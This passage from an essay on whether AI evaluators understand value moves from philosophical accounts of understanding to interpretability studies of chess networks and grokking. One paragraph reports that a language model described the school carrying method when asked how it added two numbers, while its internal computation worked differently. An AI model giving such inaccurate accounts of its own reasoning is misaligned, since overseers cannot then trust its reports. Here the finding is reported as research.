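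None of this requires her to know what D tastes like, which is the kind of knowledge Paul thinks people can get only by having the experience.

### Understanding as competence

On a rival view, understanding is just reliable competence. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot might behave in all the ways essential to speaking a language. He held that people could then say it knows the language as rightly as they say this of a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different.

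Competence comes in degrees, so on this view understanding does too. An evaluator that correctly grades 60% of new dishes understands them a little, and one that correctly grades 95% understands them much better. This view also doesn't require anyone to give reasons. A nurse who recognises infections before she can explain how seems to understand something about infection, though she would struggle to satisfy Hills's full list.

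Block's table is the obvious counterexample to the claim that competence is enough for understanding, because it is perfectly competent. A defender could reply that understanding requires competence without a table that grows exponentially. Block answers that this gives up the original claim, because it makes intelligence depend on how a system works inside as well as on what it does. He adds that the new condition would also count other doubtful machines as intelligent. A computer could imitate a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in her body, and the calculation would not grow exponentially as the conversation went on, but Block thinks the computer would not be doing philosophy.

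The concession matters little if one only wants to judge real evaluators, since none of them could be a complete table. A harder problem is that the percentage of cases an evaluator gets right depends on which cases one tests. KataGo would do very well on a random sample of Go positions, even though it badly misjudged rings of stones. To measure understanding, a defender of the competence view therefore has to test cases in which the things that matter have changed. Grimm and Hills would want to test the same cases, but they would not agree that understanding is only success in them.

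### Four tests

An evaluator that understands what makes an outcome good should grade close variants of it correctly and change its grade when the reason for the grade no longer applies. We can also test whether it can report what a grade depends on and whether it can detect that it has no basis for one. Block's complete table could pass all four tests because its makers could have listed every variant, so the tests are informative only about evaluators whose stored grades don't cover every case. The following table shows what each kind of evaluator can do in principle.

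| Evaluator | Grades close variants | Responds when the reason is gone | Reports what the grade depends on | Detects that it has no basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value table | Only if they share a row | Only after new rewards | No | If it also counts visits |
| Store of cases | If similar options have similar values | If the change affects similarity | It can list cases, but not what they share | If it sets a minimum similarity |
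| Learned function | If its features include what matters | If the reason is one of its features | Easily for a simple rule, not for a large network | If it also estimates uncertainty |
| Evaluator with a world model | If the model includes what matters | If the reason affects the prediction | By comparing predictions | For new outcomes, but not for effects the model omits |

If the cook makes dish B slightly milder, with a spice of 0.75 instead of 0.8, a table with one row per dish has no entry for the new version. It returns the starting value of 0, although it gives the original B 5.81. A store of cases does much better because the original B is a very close match. The diner's simplest rule gives the new version 2 + 2.5 + 1.33 = 5.83, compared with 6 for the original.

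Close variants can differ enormously in value. Adding a single peanut hardly changes a dish, but it can make the dish dangerous for someone with an allergy. An evaluator that relies on overall similarity will miss this difference, and a learned function can account for it only if peanuts are among its features.

Suppose the kitchen leaves the honey out of dish C, so that its sweetness falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The value table keeps C's grade at 4.00 until the diner eats the new version. Averaging over similar dishes, with one case per dish, lowers C's grade from 6.8 to 5.3. Her simple rule lowers it from 8 to 4, which is right because C now matches A in both features.

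The rule passes because sweetness is one of its features. A rule can also use a feature that only tends to accompany the real reason a dish is good. If the restaurant's expensive dishes have been better because their fish was fresher, a rule could learn to give points for price. It would grade the usual menu accurately, but it would raise a dish's grade if the restaurant raised its price, and it would still grade an expensive dish highly after the fish had gone off.

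An evaluator with a world model can respond to reasons that its features leave out. The diner valued D at −2 because she thought there was an 80% chance that the honey would burn. Suppose the cook turns down the flame and the chance falls to 5%. D is now worth

0.05 × (−5) + 0.95 × 10 = 9.25

She can make this change without eating D or revising her opinion of burnt food. In a revaluation experiment, a rat passes a similar test when it stops working for food it no longer wants.

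Even this evaluator can fail if it has stored a value for the wrong reason. Suppose the diner gives burnt food −5 only because she once ate some on a day when she had a stomach bug. The burning didn't make her ill, but predicting more accurately what will happen in the pan won't correct the grade.

The third test is easy for a simple rule to pass. D's grade of 10 is made up of 2.67 points for spice, 5.33 for sweetness and 2 that every dish gets. But this only explains how the rule calculates the grade. We could explain the grades from a rule that gave points for price just as clearly, and the explanation wouldn't identify anything that made the food good.

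A language model's explanation of its own reasoning may not describe what happened inside it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the network estimated roughly how large the answer would be, and another part worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught at school, which involves carrying the 1. People's explanations can be unreliable too. People who condemn the brother and sister in the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's story, which Railton and Greene discuss, may offer reasons that the story has already ruled out.

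An evaluator can pass the fourth test with very little understanding. A program could count visits in its value table and decline to grade anything with a count of 0, such as D. More sophisticated evaluators can do worse, as the Go programs did when they were confident about positions their training had hardly covered. The test with the missing reason is much more informative because it can distinguish an evaluator that responds to what makes an outcome good from one that responds to whatever usually comes with it.

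### Playing chess without looking ahead

When the evaluator is a large network, researchers can also examine its internal workings. Much of this research uses chess, where a very strong program can provide approximately correct grades and researchers can easily make small changes to a position.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network on positions from 10 million games. For each position, Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible continuations, had estimated the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion examples. The network estimated those chances from the board alone and played the move with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there.

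The network can't have done this by looking up positions in a table. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so even if the 15 billion training examples were all different, they would cover fewer than one in 10²⁹. The network also had only 270 million adjustable numbers, about one for every 55 examples, so it had to compress what it learned.

The network learned to grade positions from Stockfish's grades, but unlike Jones, who needs a grandmaster to supply each move, it could grade positions that Stockfish had never graded for it. By Block's standard, its grade for a new position is its own work. But it may still be using thousands of shallow patterns that happen to predict Stockfish's estimates.

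In some easily won positions, the network gave several moves almost the same very high chance of winning, then moved back and forth between them without finishing the game. Its estimates were accurate, since each move kept the win within reach, but they were too similar to guide it towards checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

### Future moves inside the network

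In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether the network in Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, relied on more than shallow patterns. The program normally combines its network with a search, but they examined the network alone as it proposed a move.

The researchers used puzzles in which a good first move works only because of a strong move later on. While the network processed a puzzle, they replaced its internal signals for one square with signals from a slightly different position. This made little difference for most squares, but for the square where the later move would land, it often made the network much less likely to find the right first move. They also trained a simple program that predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal signals with 92% accuracy.

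That kind of reading alone would show only that the information was present. Jenner and colleagues showed that the network also used it by changing the signals. The first move in such a puzzle may give up a piece, and it is good only because of what comes later. The network's choice depended partly on the later move, so it responded to at least part of what made the first move good.

Jenner and colleagues chose only puzzles that a weaker network got wrong and that had a single clear line of best play, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The results also concern the part of the system that proposes moves, not the part that estimates the chance of winning, although the two share most of the network. A sceptic can add that representing one future move is much less than comparing many possible futures. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior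 of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs that the same network considers alternative lines and can use information about moves up to seven turns ahead, though the extent varies a lot with the position.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If a network has learned what makes positions good, people might be able to learn from it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched AlphaZero's internal signals for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and it seemed to be missing from human games.

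Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four did better on the new ones. Because they had not seen these positions before, they could not simply accept individual moves from AlphaZero and had to find the right move themselves, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list.

With only four players, chance or practice could explain some of the improvement. The experiment is also better evidence about the grandmasters' understanding than about AlphaZero's, because they may have worked out for themselves why the moves were good, even if AlphaZero didn't understand why. Still, the patterns must have contained something general, or studying them would not have helped with new positions.

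### From a table to a rule

A network trained on simple sums shows more clearly how a rule can replace memorised answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. The network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it got those right and nearly all the others wrong, much like a table with gaps. After much more training, it got almost all the sums right.

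The network had learned to represent numbers as angles and to add them by combining rotations. When Nanda and colleagues removed the signals that carried these angles, its performance collapsed, but removing the other signals did no harm. This method of adding also worked for sums the network had not seen in training.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use this kind of evidence in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that a network has conceptual understanding when an internal feature connects the many forms in which something can appear. It understands the state of the world when it connects such features to represent facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding when one procedure replaces memorised facts, as in the clock sums.

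Their account fits the view that understanding comes in degrees, but it considers how a system gets its answers as well as how often they are right, which makes it less vulnerable to Block's example. They also warn that networks often use several mechanisms at once, so a network may have a sound procedure for a problem and still rely partly on memorised answers or crude shortcuts. Evidence that a network understands one kind of case is therefore only weak evidence that it understands another.

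A sceptic may accept all these findings and still deny that a chess network understands why a position is good. The network may represent how a sacrifice leads to checkmate, but nothing in its training explains why checkmate is worth having. The rules of chess and the network's designers set that value, just as Samuel fixed the value of pieces in his checkers program. By that standard, people also understand less than they suppose. The diner can explain that a dish is good because it is sweet, but if asked what is good about sweetness, she may only be able to say that she likes it.
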